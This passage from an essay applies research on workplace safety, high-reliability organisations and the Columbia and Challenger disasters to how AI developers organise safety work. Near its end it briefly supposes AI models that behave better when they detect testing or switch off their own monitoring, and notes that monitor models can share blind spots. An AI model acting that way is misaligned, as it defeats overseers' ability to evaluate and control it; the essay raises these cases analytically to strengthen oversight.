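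What leaders pay attention to may also matter. In research listed on the World Management Survey's page of healthcare papers, hospitals whose boards paid more attention to clinical quality had managers who monitored it better. This is another correlation. An attentive board might improve the managers, or good managers might give the board better figures.

### A letter and twenty pamphlets

*Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* (Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues, 2026) describes a large experiment on workplace safety in Chile in 2013. The team worked with the Asociación Chilena de Seguridad, a non-profit insurer that also trains workers and treats the injured, and studied 12,761 small firms with an average of 14 workers.

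The insurer's experts had just visited all of these firms and sent each manager a safety plan. The plans were legalistic and ran to 30 or 40 pages, so probably few managers read them. The researchers picked about 5,000 of the firms at random and posted each manager a letter and 20 pamphlets. The letter described accident prevention as a joint effort and asked the manager to pass the pamphlets on to workers. The pamphlets named up to three of the firm's main risks and pointed to training courses on them. They also told workers that an expert had visited and that their manager now had a plan, so a manager who handed them out would have found the plan harder to forget.

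Accidents per worker were about 15% lower in these firms than in the rest, and the difference lasted throughout the 15 months the researchers followed them. The firms started with about 48 accidents a year per 1,000 workers, so the mailing prevented about seven of these a year. Injured workers also lost roughly 10% fewer days per accident, though that result is a little less certain. The firms took more training courses on the risks named in the pamphlets, and the researchers roughly estimate that this explains nearly half of the fall in accidents. The firms did not hire more workers.

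The 15% reduction is an average over every firm the researchers chose, including those that didn't use the pamphlets. In a follow-up survey, 44% of managers remembered the package, and 84% of those said they had handed the pamphlets out, which suggests that at least 37% of the firms used them. If all of the benefit came from that 37%, accidents there must have fallen by about 40%, which would be a large effect for a pamphlet. More firms may have used the pamphlets than their managers remembered, or the true average effect may be somewhat below 15%.

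Other reasons for caution are that the data cover only reported, non-fatal accidents, and that the researchers publicly registered the experiment more than a year after it began. The registration therefore can't prove that they had fixed their analysis in advance, although they offer to share the original proposal.

They also emailed some managers, again chosen at random, about how their firm's accident record compared with its industry's, what they were supposed to do under the plan, or what accidents cost. The emails alone had no measurable effect, but the pamphlets reduced accidents only in firms whose manager had also been sent an email. This result is tentative because managers opened only 24% of the emails. If it is right, making a firm safer requires informing both its manager and its workers.

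### Where the pamphlets worked

Brahm and colleagues then split the firms in several ways to see where the effect came from. Three of the splits were at the median. The table gives the change in accidents a year per 1,000 workers, measured 12 months after the mailing.

| Firms divided by | Dividing line | Change in firms below the line | Change in firms above the line | Evidence that the two groups differ |
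|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff turnover | 5% a month | 15 fewer | 2 more (could be chance) | Strong |
| Competitors in the same industry and region | 20 firms | 13 fewer | None | Fairly strong |
| Workers per supervisor | 8 | 9 fewer | 1 fewer (could be chance) | Weak |

Only firms with stable staff, few competitors and close supervision seem to have benefited. The researchers' explanation is that cooperation depends on people expecting to keep working together. Managers have little reason to train workers who will soon leave, and those workers gain little from learning the firm's procedures. Supervisors with fewer workers can also discuss the details with each of them.

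Brahm and colleagues stress that these results are exploratory. The researchers chose at random who got pamphlets, but they did not assign turnover at random, so firms that keep their staff may also pay better or have more sensible owners. Either could be the real reason the pamphlets worked there. Dividing a sample in enough ways will also produce some differences by chance. The result for supervision is the least certain of the three, which is unfortunate because span of control is the factor a company can most easily change.

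More surprisingly, the pamphlets helped most at firms that already had some safety practices but still had obvious gaps. Firms with poor safety records did not respond, perhaps because handing out the pamphlets would have exposed a long list of expensive problems. Cheap appeals for cooperation may therefore have the least effect at the most dangerous firms.

### Safety committees in Bangladesh

Management quality mattered more in a trial that followed the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building, which killed 1,134 people. Bangladesh then required factories to set up safety committees of managers and workers, and a group of 29 foreign clothing companies agreed to make their suppliers comply. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) arranged for the group to begin enforcement at a randomly chosen half of 84 factories that together employed nearly 92,000 people.

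The enforcement made the committees more active. After about four months, 56% of them had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of committees in the other factories. Physical safety improved by 0.16 standard deviations, a small gain. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, about 15% fewer workers visited the clinic each day.

Boudreau planned from the start to compare well-managed and badly managed factories, so this comparison deserves more trust than the Chilean subgroups. Compliance and safety improved much more in the well-managed factories. In the badly managed ones, safety did not improve and workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Well-managed factories differ from badly managed ones in other ways too, but the results suggest that outside pressure needs a competent organisation to act on it. If the same holds for AI, a regulator could impose the same rule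 on two developers and really change only one of them.

In this trial, the number of injuries in the factories' official registers rose by about 25% where the committees were stronger. The rise came from minor injuries and was too uncertain to rule out chance. Boudreau had expected something like it, since an active committee investigates accidents and makes workers more willing to report them. So if an AI developer discloses more incidents after it reforms its safety work, that may be a sign that the reform is working.

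The other detail is that in 13 of the 36 factories that had gone through the programme by the researchers' second visit, the committee had not done its risk assessment, although the clothing companies' records showed that it had. A couple of factories had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. Monitors checked by email, by telephone and in person, but missed this. It is an example of the paper bureaucracy described in the opening section.

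### Certificates and a say in the work

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace safety, since replaced by ISO 45001. It required workplaces to have certain processes and procedures, but not to reach any particular injury rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data. Certified workplaces were safer, but partly because workplaces that were already safer were more likely to seek certification.

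The study paired certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time. Suppose both groups start with 50 cases of injury or illness a year, and the uncertified workplaces fall to 45 while the certified ones fall to 36. The general trend accounts for five of the 14 fewer cases at certified workplaces. The other nine, a fifth of 45, are the estimated effect of certification. The study's actual estimate was also a reduction of about 20%, and 24% for cases serious enough to move a worker to another job or restrict their duties.

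This method removes differences that existed at the start, but not ones that arise at the same time as the certificate. If a new plant manager sets out to cut injuries and applies for certification as one of ten measures, the estimate includes the effect of all ten. So 20% probably overstates the effect of the standard itself, though a buyer choosing between two suppliers may not care which measures worked.

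*Human Resource Management Practices and Organizational Injury Rates* (Turner, Barling and colleagues, 2021) tried to separate the effects of five management practices, and found that only empowerment, which means giving employees more say in decisions about their work, predicted fewer injuries. The researchers had expected the other four to help too: careful hiring, extensive training, performance appraisal and high pay. Independent observers audited 49 British organisations, each on a single site. The researchers then took injury figures from a national regulator for one and two years later, and allowed for the size of the organisation and the risks of its industry.

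The study's design is careful, since the people who rated the management had nothing to do with the injury figures. But with only 49 organisations, it is hard to separate the effects of five practices that often occur together, and a practice would need a large effect to be detected. The study therefore gives little reason to cut training, which seems to have produced much of the improvement in Chile. The result for empowerment is easier to believe because other evidence agrees with it. Turner and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Lauver and Trank, in which organisations that shared decision-making more widely had fewer injuries. The committees in Bangladesh also worked mainly by improving the flow of information between workers and managers.

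Some practices that count as good management may make work more dangerous. The World Management Survey scores companies higher for rewarding good performance. In Kaminski's 2001 study of 86 manufacturers, companies that tied pay to performance had more injuries. A worker paid by the piece has a reason to remove a machine's guard if it slows the work. In an AI company, a bonus for launching on time could give staff a similar reason to cut testing short.

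### From factories to AI companies

Researchers could do these studies because accidents were common. In a Chilean firm with 14 workers, the pamphlets prevented about one accident every ten years, and researchers could detect the effect only because there were thousands of firms. The world has perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers, and the harms that worry people most have never happened, so nobody will be able to compare catastrophe rates between well-managed and badly managed developers.

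Researchers could count frequent events in AI companies, such as launches that went ahead before a test had finished or monitoring alerts that nobody looked at. Management could plausibly affect these much as it affects workplace accidents. But fewer small failures need not mean a lower risk of a large one, just as a low injury rate can coexist with a growing danger of disaster. CDC's *What Measures Can Companies Use to Evaluate Safety Management Practices* points out that even for ordinary injuries, counts give little information on causes.

 

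Hospitals and factories mostly know how to prevent harm, for example by treating heart attacks promptly and putting guards on machines, and good management makes sure they do so every time. Some safety work in AI companies is similar, such as running a required test or restricting access to a model, and better management should help with it. Aligning a highly capable model is different if David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, is right that nobody knows how to do it. Management could still give researchers time and honest feedback, but none of these studies measured whether that leads to discoveries.

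AI companies also differ from factories in who is at risk. Factory workers see the hazards up close and are the ones who get hurt, so giving them more say lets people with knowledge and a strong motive to prevent accidents make the decisions. AI researchers have the knowledge, but a bad release would mostly harm outsiders, and many researchers own shares that would gain value from a successful one. The hospital studies are closer in this respect, because patients die from mistakes that staff make.

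The Chilean results may apply better to a safety team and its manager than to a whole AI company. A company with thousands of employees has little in common with a Chilean firm of 14, but a single safety team may be nearly that small, as OpenAI's Superalignment team was. The factories in Bangladesh were closer to the size of an AI developer, averaging about 1,100 workers, but the gains there were smaller and harder to detect.

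Despite their frequent departures, most AI developers would probably count as stable firms in the Chilean study, which drew the line at turnover of 5% a month, or about 60% a year. Its results on turnover therefore don't imply that AI companies would get nothing from such a programme. Reorganisation may be the more serious problem. When a company disbands a safety team and spreads its members around, they still count as retained staff, but each has a new manager and has to build up trust again. The Chilean data would miss this, because they recorded only whether people left the firm.

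### Why competition can help and hurt

Competition improved the management of English hospitals, but the Chilean pamphlets worked only where firms faced little competition. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The English study estimated how a rival changes the general quality of management, while the Chilean study tested whether firms with many competitors responded to a particular appeal for cooperation. A firm could be better managed because of its rivals and still ignore the pamphlets.

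The effect of competition also depends on what organisations compete over. English public hospitals don't charge patients, so they can't compete on price, and keeping patients alive is a large part of what they offer. A Chilean shop or farm competes for customers who rarely know how many of its workers got hurt. Competition there may reduce the profits that make a long working relationship worth protecting, and it gives workers more employers to leave for. Brahm and colleagues also mention that firms with few competitors may simply have more money to spend on safety. By contrast, other research finds that a threat from outside makes people within a group cooperate more. The English evidence on competition is stronger than the Chilean because only the English evidence comes from a natural experiment.

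Both situations partly apply to AI companies. Competition should push developers to manage reliability well because customers notice faulty products, though they don't notice skipped safety tests. Developers also compete for the same researchers, who can leave for a rival when cooperation breaks down, as in the Chilean explanation. Competition could therefore improve a developer's general management while weakening the part of its safety work that customers can't check.

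## Is a formal organisation safer than a loose one?

Written rules make an organisation safer when people already know how to do the work and someone can enforce the rules even when that delays a launch. They help less, and can do harm, when nobody knows the right procedure. A frontier AI developer does both kinds of work, often in the same team, so it has to choose which decisions to formalise. No study appears to have compared safety failures at formal and loose AI companies, so the evidence comes from older industries, internet start-ups and the accounts of former employees.

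### Rules and changing work

Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker gave the classic argument for loose organisation in *The Management of Innovation* (1961), using case studies of British firms, many of which were trying to move into electronics. They called a firm "mechanistic" if it relied on fixed jobs, written procedures and orders from above. In an "organic" firm, jobs shifted with the problem, and people consulted whoever knew about it. Mechanistic firms coped well while their products and markets stayed the same, but organic firms did better when these kept changing. Change creates unforeseen problems that no job description covers, and staff in a mechanistic firm tend to pass these up to a boss who knows less about them.

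AI companies may not be better off staying loose, even though AI changes at least as fast as electronics did in the 1950s. Sine, Mitsuhashi and Kirsch (2006), in *Revisiting Burns and Stalker*, studied new internet firms between 1996 and 2001, a period that included both the dot-com boom and the crash. Firms performed better if their founding teams had more formal roles, more specialised jobs and more people doing administrative work. The explanation builds on the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 argument that new organisations are fragile because everyone is learning a new job at once, among strangers. A start-up lacks the habits that an old firm can fall back on when it relaxes its rules.

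Both findings can be true. A few founders who have agreed on their roles are still far less formal than a car maker, and a firm's first ten rules probably help more than its next thousand. Sine and colleagues also measured business performance, not safety, and founders who organise themselves early may be more capable in other ways. Their result counts against the idea that a fast-moving field excuses a company from deciding who is responsible for what, but it gives little idea of how much paperwork a developer with thousands of employees needs.

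### Rules that help and rules that only constrain

Studies that measure only how many rules people work under contradict each other. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) reviews dozens of them. In a 1978 study of an electronics firm and a radio station, formal rules were associated with more stress, more absences and less innovation. A 1981 study of technical professionals found that formal procedures made them feel less alienated on balance, mainly by clarifying what their job was. The evidence on innovation is also mixed. In a 1991 review of the research, more formal manufacturers and other businesses mostly innovated more, while most studies of service and non-profit organisations found the reverse.

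Adler and Borys think the results conflict because researchers counted rules without asking what the rules were for. "Enabling" rules pass on what colleagues have learned and help people deal with surprises. "Coercive" rules are meant to extract effort from staff whom managers don't trust, and to show afterwards who disobeyed. Rules on the same subject can be of either kind. For example, an AI company's checklist for the last week before it releases a model could be enabling or coercive.

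| Situation | Checklist that only constrains | Checklist that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for biological weapons skills | "Complete the biology test. Sign here." | "Test the final version, because late training can add skills. See the attached March report, our best so far." |
| The test software breaks | "Notify the Release Office and await instructions." | "Fix it if you can, note what you changed and run the test again. Otherwise call the test's owner." |
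| Someone changes the model after testing | "Make no changes without a vice president's approval." | "New filter: repeat the two-hour test. New training, or any doubt: repeat everything." |
| A tester objects to the release | "Submit Form 7." | "Tell the release lead, who must reply in writing within a day. The release waits. Everyone on the project can see the objection and the reply." |

The right-hand column follows the four features that Adler and Borys use to tell the two kinds of rule apart: staff can fix a breakdown themselves, they know the reason for each step, they can see how their work fits into the whole process, and they have some choice in how they do the work. The third row resembles a case that Borys studied, in which engineers in a hurry secretly skipped steps in a procedure for small design changes. A task force found that some of those steps were safe to skip, so it wrote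 four versions of the procedure and guidance on choosing between them, which let the engineers skip those steps openly.

An AI company might find the same thing if it asked its testers which steps they skip, without threatening them. It would also learn which of those steps they should not have skipped.

The left-hand column is easier to write, and a lawyer might prefer it. Adler and Borys describe a company, proud of its new quality certificate, whose engineers wrote procedures and had workers sign them like contracts. The workers thought the signatures were meant to protect their bosses, and they worked around the procedures. Good rules can also be misused. At another company, managers took a system meant to make design changes easier to follow and used it to embarrass rival departments, until a senior manager stepped in.

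Adler and Borys' theory is about how employees feel about rules rather than how many accidents they have. Resentful staff probably hide more and report less, but the article doesn't test that. The theory also assumes that staff broadly share the organisation's goals. A launch team and a safety team usually do, but they may not in the week before a release, when the launch team can use any discretion a rule allows to argue its way out of it. The most important line in the helpful checklist is therefore "The release waits", which is as coercive as anything in the other column. A sensible company would help people with the testing but give them very little choice about waiting for the results.

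### Strict routine and flexible crises

Some organisations are both strict and flexible. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying them at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations, meaning ones that run a dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Their main examples were US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity networks.

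La Porte and Paula Consolini described in 1991 how authority shifts in such places. In quiet periods, people follow rank and written procedure. When work becomes fast and uncertain, as when aircraft are landing one after another, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, and senior officers defer to juniors. In an emergency, such as a fire on deck, the crew take up roles they have assigned and rehearsed beforehand.

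An AI company could copy this fairly easily. It could state in writing that any engineer on duty may shut off a misbehaving model without asking anyone, and that only a named executive may turn it back on. Staff would then practise shutting it off. The rule is formal, but it gives power to whoever is monitoring the model at the time. Without it, a loose company might become hierarchical in a crisis, because a junior engineer who is unsure of having permission will try to reach someone senior.

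Long experience is not always essential. Air traffic control and electricity companies rely on careful selection, stable teams and years of practice. But Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts point out that the Navy does very well with a young crew, even though half of a carrier's officers leave each year and the working environment has to be rebuilt from scratch about every 18 months. The jobs stay the same as people come and go, and the crew train constantly.

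The Berkeley group mostly studied organisations that already had good records. Their work helps describe how reliable organisations operate, but it is weak evidence of what makes them reliable, because organisations that have accidents may also drill their staff and defer to experts. An aircraft carrier's crew also launches and lands aircraft thousands of times, so it learns quickly whether a procedure works. An AI developer releases a major model a few times a year and may never learn how close it came to a disaster.

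### Accidents that good management can't prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic after writing a paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. Their complexity means that small faults interact in ways no designer foresaw and no operator can understand in time. Because they are tightly coupled, with no slack between the parts, one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

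Extra safeguards may not help, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown. Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need central control, because an improvised fix in one place can cause damage in another. High-reliability researchers reply that a trained crew can switch between the two approaches, but Perrow doubts that anyone can do both at once.

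Perrow's theory of unavoidable accidents leaves room for management to matter, although many people read it otherwise. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defines a "normal" accident as one that happens even though everyone tries very hard to be safe. Chernobyl doesn't meet that definition, and neither does the 2011 meltdown at Fukushima, whose operator eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly. Perrow also blames management for the Bhopal gas leak, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and BP's spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He is the leading theorist of unavoidable accidents, so his view that most of the famous accidents were avoidable suggests that improving management is worthwhile.

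The definition makes the theory hard to test. An inquiry into almost any disaster will find some manager who ignored something, and the accident then stops counting as normal. Perrow's practical advice holds up better. He recommended building systems out of modules, so that a failure in one doesn't spread, and abandoning dangerous systems that can't be divided in this way. An AI company has some choice about how tightly its systems are coupled to the rest of the world. A model that only its own staff use, in a sealed-off environment, is loosely coupled, because people can stop and investigate. Thousands of agents with access to customers' email, code and bank accounts are tightly coupled, and a clear formal structure within the company would do little to slow down a failure among them.

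### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The limits of safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified records on US nuclear weapons to test the optimists' theory against the pessimists'. This was a hard case for the pessimists because the military had money, discipline and every reason to avoid an accident, and no weapon had ever gone off by mistake. According to Robertson's review of the book, also titled *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan compared the two theories' predictions with what happened during the Cuban missile crisis, in the early-warning system and in the crash of a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber near Thule in Greenland, then looked at a 1973 alert to see what the military had learned.

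During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota saw a bear climbing the fence, mistook it for a saboteur and set off an alarm that also rang at other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so pilots ran to take off in interceptor planes armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The alarm was a safety measure, and no one had imagined that it could start an attack.

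Sagan sided with the pessimists. According to Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* (2014), Sagan described the American nuclear complex as having all the features of an organisation prone to normal accidents. Sagan's conference paper *Limits of safety* gives three reasons: backup devices often shared a hidden flaw, failures spread fast, and people with their own interests to protect didn't learn properly from near misses. Borrie adds an example of competing interests from the 1970s, when government scientists wanted to fit extra safety devices to warheads but the Air Force resisted because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

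The point about backups also applies to AI companies that use one model to monitor another. Suppose two monitoring models each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only one in a hundred. But if they share a blind spot because the company trained them on similar data, together they could miss as many as one in ten, and the second monitor would make the company more confident but hardly any safer. A manager can't detect this by counting safeguards, so someone has to test whether they fail together.

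It is less clear whether Sagan won the argument. An optimist can answer that the layers of protection worked, because the officer reached the runway and no weapon exploded. Sagan would say that the layers had all failed and that individual good sense, or luck, prevented an accident. A near miss fits either theory, so the way to tell them apart is to look at what the organisation does next. Finding the faulty wiring and checking every other base would support the optimists, but Sagan found too little of that. However, he studied only one military, whose secrecy made learning unusually hard. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) think that both camps have framed the problem badly and that engineers should analyse and control the system as a whole.

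### What happens to bad news

Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, sorted organisations by how they treat unwelcome information. In a "pathological" culture, people hoard information as a source of power and punish whoever brings bad news. In a "bureaucratic" culture, they pass it through the proper channels, where it may stall because people see it as another department's problem. In a "generative" culture, people look for bad news, thank the colleague who brings it and try to fix the cause. The label "bureaucratic" is misleading, because an organisation with many formal rules, such as an aircraft carrier, can still be generative.

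The evidence for the typology is suggestive but not strong. Westrum drew on cases in aviation and medicine. The best-known numbers come from surveys of software professionals. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports that teams with a more generative culture tended to deliver software faster and more reliably. But the same people rated both their culture and their results, so a cheerful team may have scored both too high, and shipping reliable software is different from preventing a catastrophe. The Bangladeshi factories provide some support for the idea, because stronger safety committees there seem to have made workers more willing to report minor injuries.

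Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that "no bad news" cultures are widespread in information technology, as are constant rush and safety rituals that nobody connects to reducing risk. They reject the idea that past disasters were freak events, because in case after case somebody inside the organisation knew of the danger. Their remedies include senior posts for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who can't stop finding fault. The article applies lessons from old accidents to AI and doesn't measure how common these habits are in AI companies. Even so, employing curmudgeons costs little compared with most safety measures, and a company can check whether it promotes them.

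### How people describe working there

*Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025) is one of the fullest first-hand descriptions of daily work at a frontier developer. Calvin French-Owen, who had earlier co-founded a software company, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and helped build Codex, its coding agent. When he arrived, he asked about the plan for the next quarter and was told there wasn't one, though there was by the time he left. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and three or four rival prototypes of Codex existed before the company chose to launch one. When the Codex team needed experienced engineers from ChatGPT, it got two the next day, and it built the product in seven weeks.

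The company French-Owen describes resembles what Burns and Stalker called an organic firm. He also describes the drawbacks. Teams usually made the decisions about work they planned to do, so the company ended up with half a dozen versions of the same basic software. Changes broke the shared code more often than he expected. Work that researchers found boring, or thought of as solved, probably didn't get done.

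He was more positive about safety than outside critics were. He says many people worked on it, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, and less on models that might seek power. He had no grievance and says he was torn about leaving, but he worked on a product and doesn't claim to have seen how safety disputes ended. His account is also a year and a half old, and OpenAI has reorganised more than once since.

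French-Owen mentions Google only in passing, as a large company that can't change direction the way OpenAI does. Praveen Seshadri, who joined Google when it bought his start-up and left three years later, explained why in a 2023 essay, *The maze is in the mouse*. He described capable people stuck in a maze of approvals, launch processes, legal reviews and planning cycles. That was one manager's view of Google's wider business, and the AI researchers at Google DeepMind may work differently.

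A safety researcher might notice, six days before a launch, that a model seems to behave better when it can tell it is being tested. In a company like OpenAI as French-Owen describes it, the researcher can start investigating that afternoon, borrow an engineer by the next morning and message an executive on Slack, who may well reply. But if the people doing the work make the decisions, the launch team decides whether to go ahead. The researcher has to persuade them to wait, because nothing obliges them to.

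In a company like the Google that Seshadri describes, the researcher might need a week to get the engineer, but the launch already needs several signatures, and one reluctant reviewer can hold it up. Still, each reviewer may assume another has looked into the problem, or the concern may not fit any of the forms.

Safety research therefore mostly needs a loose organisation, where it is easy to start things, while control over releases needs a layered one, where it is easy to stop them. A company that complains of too much process may be right about its research but wrong about its launches. Much of safety testing consists of running last month's tests again on this month's model. A company that follows its researchers' curiosity will tend to neglect this boring work unless it makes someone responsible for it.

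### A company that doubles every year

OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in French-Owen's first year, by the end of which he was among the 30% who had been there longest. Hardly any theory of organisation was designed for growth that fast. Even if a company only doubles each year and nobody leaves, most of its employees will soon not know each other.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
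|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Share who were there at the start | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Share of pairs of colleagues who were both there at the start | 100% | 25% | 6% | 2% |

The bottom row matters most for a company that is informal but reliable, where colleagues accept a "no" from the person who tests the models because they know and trust that person. This trust exists between pairs of people, so it declines much faster than experience does as new colleagues join. Safety can then weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it, because the new colleagues don't know whose "no" counts.

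After a year, half of this company's staff are new. The proportion is the same among a carrier's officers, so newcomers alone needn't make the company unsafe. But a new officer takes over an existing job, with a manual and someone to teach it. In a company that doubles, half the jobs are new as well. French-Owen says that nearly all of OpenAI's leaders were doing very different work from two or three years earlier. To keep teams the same size, the company must also double its number of managers each year. If it adds none, a manager with 8 people will have 64 after three years.

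The theories mostly agree on what a growing AI company should do. It should write down who can stop a release while it is still small, even if that seems unnecessary, because Stinchcombe's problem of strangers working in new jobs returns with each year's hiring. The testers should write the testing rules and explain the reasons for them, since newcomers can't guess the reasons and rules that outsiders draft in a hurry are likely to be coercive. Research can stay loosely organised. Perrow would add that the company should keep its systems in separate pieces, because more teams and more software create more interactions that no one person understands.

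If this is right, a company that grows without doing these things should start to miss tests a few months after each burst of hiring, mostly in new teams and under new managers. If old, stable teams miss just as many, growth is a poor explanation for the missed tests.

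## What did investigations at Boeing, NASA and BP find about management?

Investigators of disasters at NASA, Boeing and BP found that people inside had seen signs of danger beforehand, but nobody with enough authority had acted on them. They mostly blamed structure: who paid the safety staff, who could grant exceptions to the rules, and which numbers reached senior management. Their accounts are detailed and often convincing, but they cover only organisations that failed.

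### Columbia and the missing photographs

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA engineers wanted military photographs of Columbia's wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) lists three requests for pictures and at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage. Managers asked the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures without explaining how, and the engineers could not easily prove that the wing was damaged without seeing it. They had a computer model of impact damage,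 but the foam that hit the wing was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was built for. The engineers' 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the senior managers' meeting, and their doubts about the model were left out.

While Columbia was in orbit, its managers were worrying about a later launch. NASA had committed to delivering Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and had given staff a screensaver counting down to that date. By December 2002 managers expected to be one or two months late, yet they kept the target, and staff were skipping or postponing tests that NASA had previously called requirements. Foam had also struck a booster rocket on a flight that October. Managers set a deadline for dealing with the problem that fell after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's. During Columbia's flight, Linda Ham,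 who chaired the mission's management team, wrote that the case for continuing to fly after October had been "lousy". The board found that she mostly wanted to know what the foam meant for the next launch.

Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the Columbia accident investigation board, said that every manager denied there was any schedule pressure, while every ordinary worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). An AI company could quickly check for the same disagreement by asking its executives and testers the same question about launch dates and comparing their answers.

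NASA's shuttle programme also lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, while NASA as a whole lost 13%. Between 1993 and 2002 the programme's workforce fell from 30,091 to 17,462. NASA's own staff on the programme fell by 55% and contractors' staff by 40%, so the number of people who could check the contractors' work fell faster than the number of contractors. In 1994 NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, called the claim that budget cuts would affect shuttle safety "a bunch of crap".

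### Safety staff who worked for the people they checked

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle. It found that the shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, safety, the technical requirements and any exceptions to them. The programme also bought its safety services from NASA's regional centres, so the safety staff depended for their jobs on the managers they were supposed to challenge. One official held four posts across a centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. Safety representatives at the meetings about the foam listened and agreed.

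NASA had documented 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, which allowed the shuttle to fly with known hazards that NASA could not eliminate through design. More than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

The board proposed an independent technical authority. It would set the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to fly, and only it could grant waivers. Headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted at the time by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

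The board drew on high-reliability theory and supported its remedy with evidence from organisations with better records. The US Navy had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and it kept authority over safety requirements away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Evidence from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, came closer to measuring the effect of independent checking. The launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the Air Force may also have bought more proven rockets and spent more on each one, so independent checking probably explains only part of the difference.

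Outsiders had been asking NASA for similar changes since the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The presidential commission on the accident recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but let the programmes keep paying for most of the safety work. Government auditors objected in 1990, an assessment team found in 1999 that safety was not independent enough, and a task force suggested in 2002 that an independent body should be able to stop a launch. An organisation can therefore accept a recommendation and create a new office but leave out the most important part, which at NASA was the funding.

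Whether the reforms after Columbia worked is hard to tell. NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times without losing another, then retired it in 2011. In 1989 a congressional research office had considered a reliability of 98%, which gives an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights. At that rate, NASA would have had a 64% chance of completing 22 safe flights without improving anything. According to a critique published by SpaceRef, NASA also turned mandatory targets for its return to flight into "goals" once they proved difficult.

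### Challenger and the danger of following the rules

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because hot gas escaped past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a booster rocket. The presidential commission blamed poor communication and bad judgement. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and by following them had come to accept a fault that the design did not allow.

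NASA came to accept damage to the seals in small steps. The designers had expected none. When damage appeared, engineers analysed it and decided that the joint could tolerate it. After that, similar damage seemed familiar, and each slightly worse case extended the range they had seen. NASA treated each safe landing as evidence that the next flight would be safe. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Formal reviews approved each step. NASA put the joint in its most critical category, later moved it to a lower one, and closed the issue in its problem-reporting system a month before the launch.

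The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting because the weather was unusually cold. They argued their case on a conference call that lasted two and a half hours. It included 34 people but no safety staff, because nobody had thought to call them. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could see that cold made the problem worse but had no data to show by how much. NASA normally expected engineers to prove that a launch was safe, but that night it wanted proof that this one was unsafe. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

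If Vaughan is right, the "amoral calculator" model from the opening section does not fit Challenger, and firing the managers would have achieved little, because their successors would have followed the same procedures with the same result.

The same drift could happen in an AI company with good intentions. Suppose its rules say that a model must never switch off its own monitoring during a test, and one model does so once in 1,000 runs. The team studies the case, decides that it was harmless and launches the model. When the next model does it three times in 1,000 runs, the team can cite a precedent, a written analysis and months of use without incident. Turcotte's rule would stop the drift at the first exception, because somebody outside the launch team would have to grant it.

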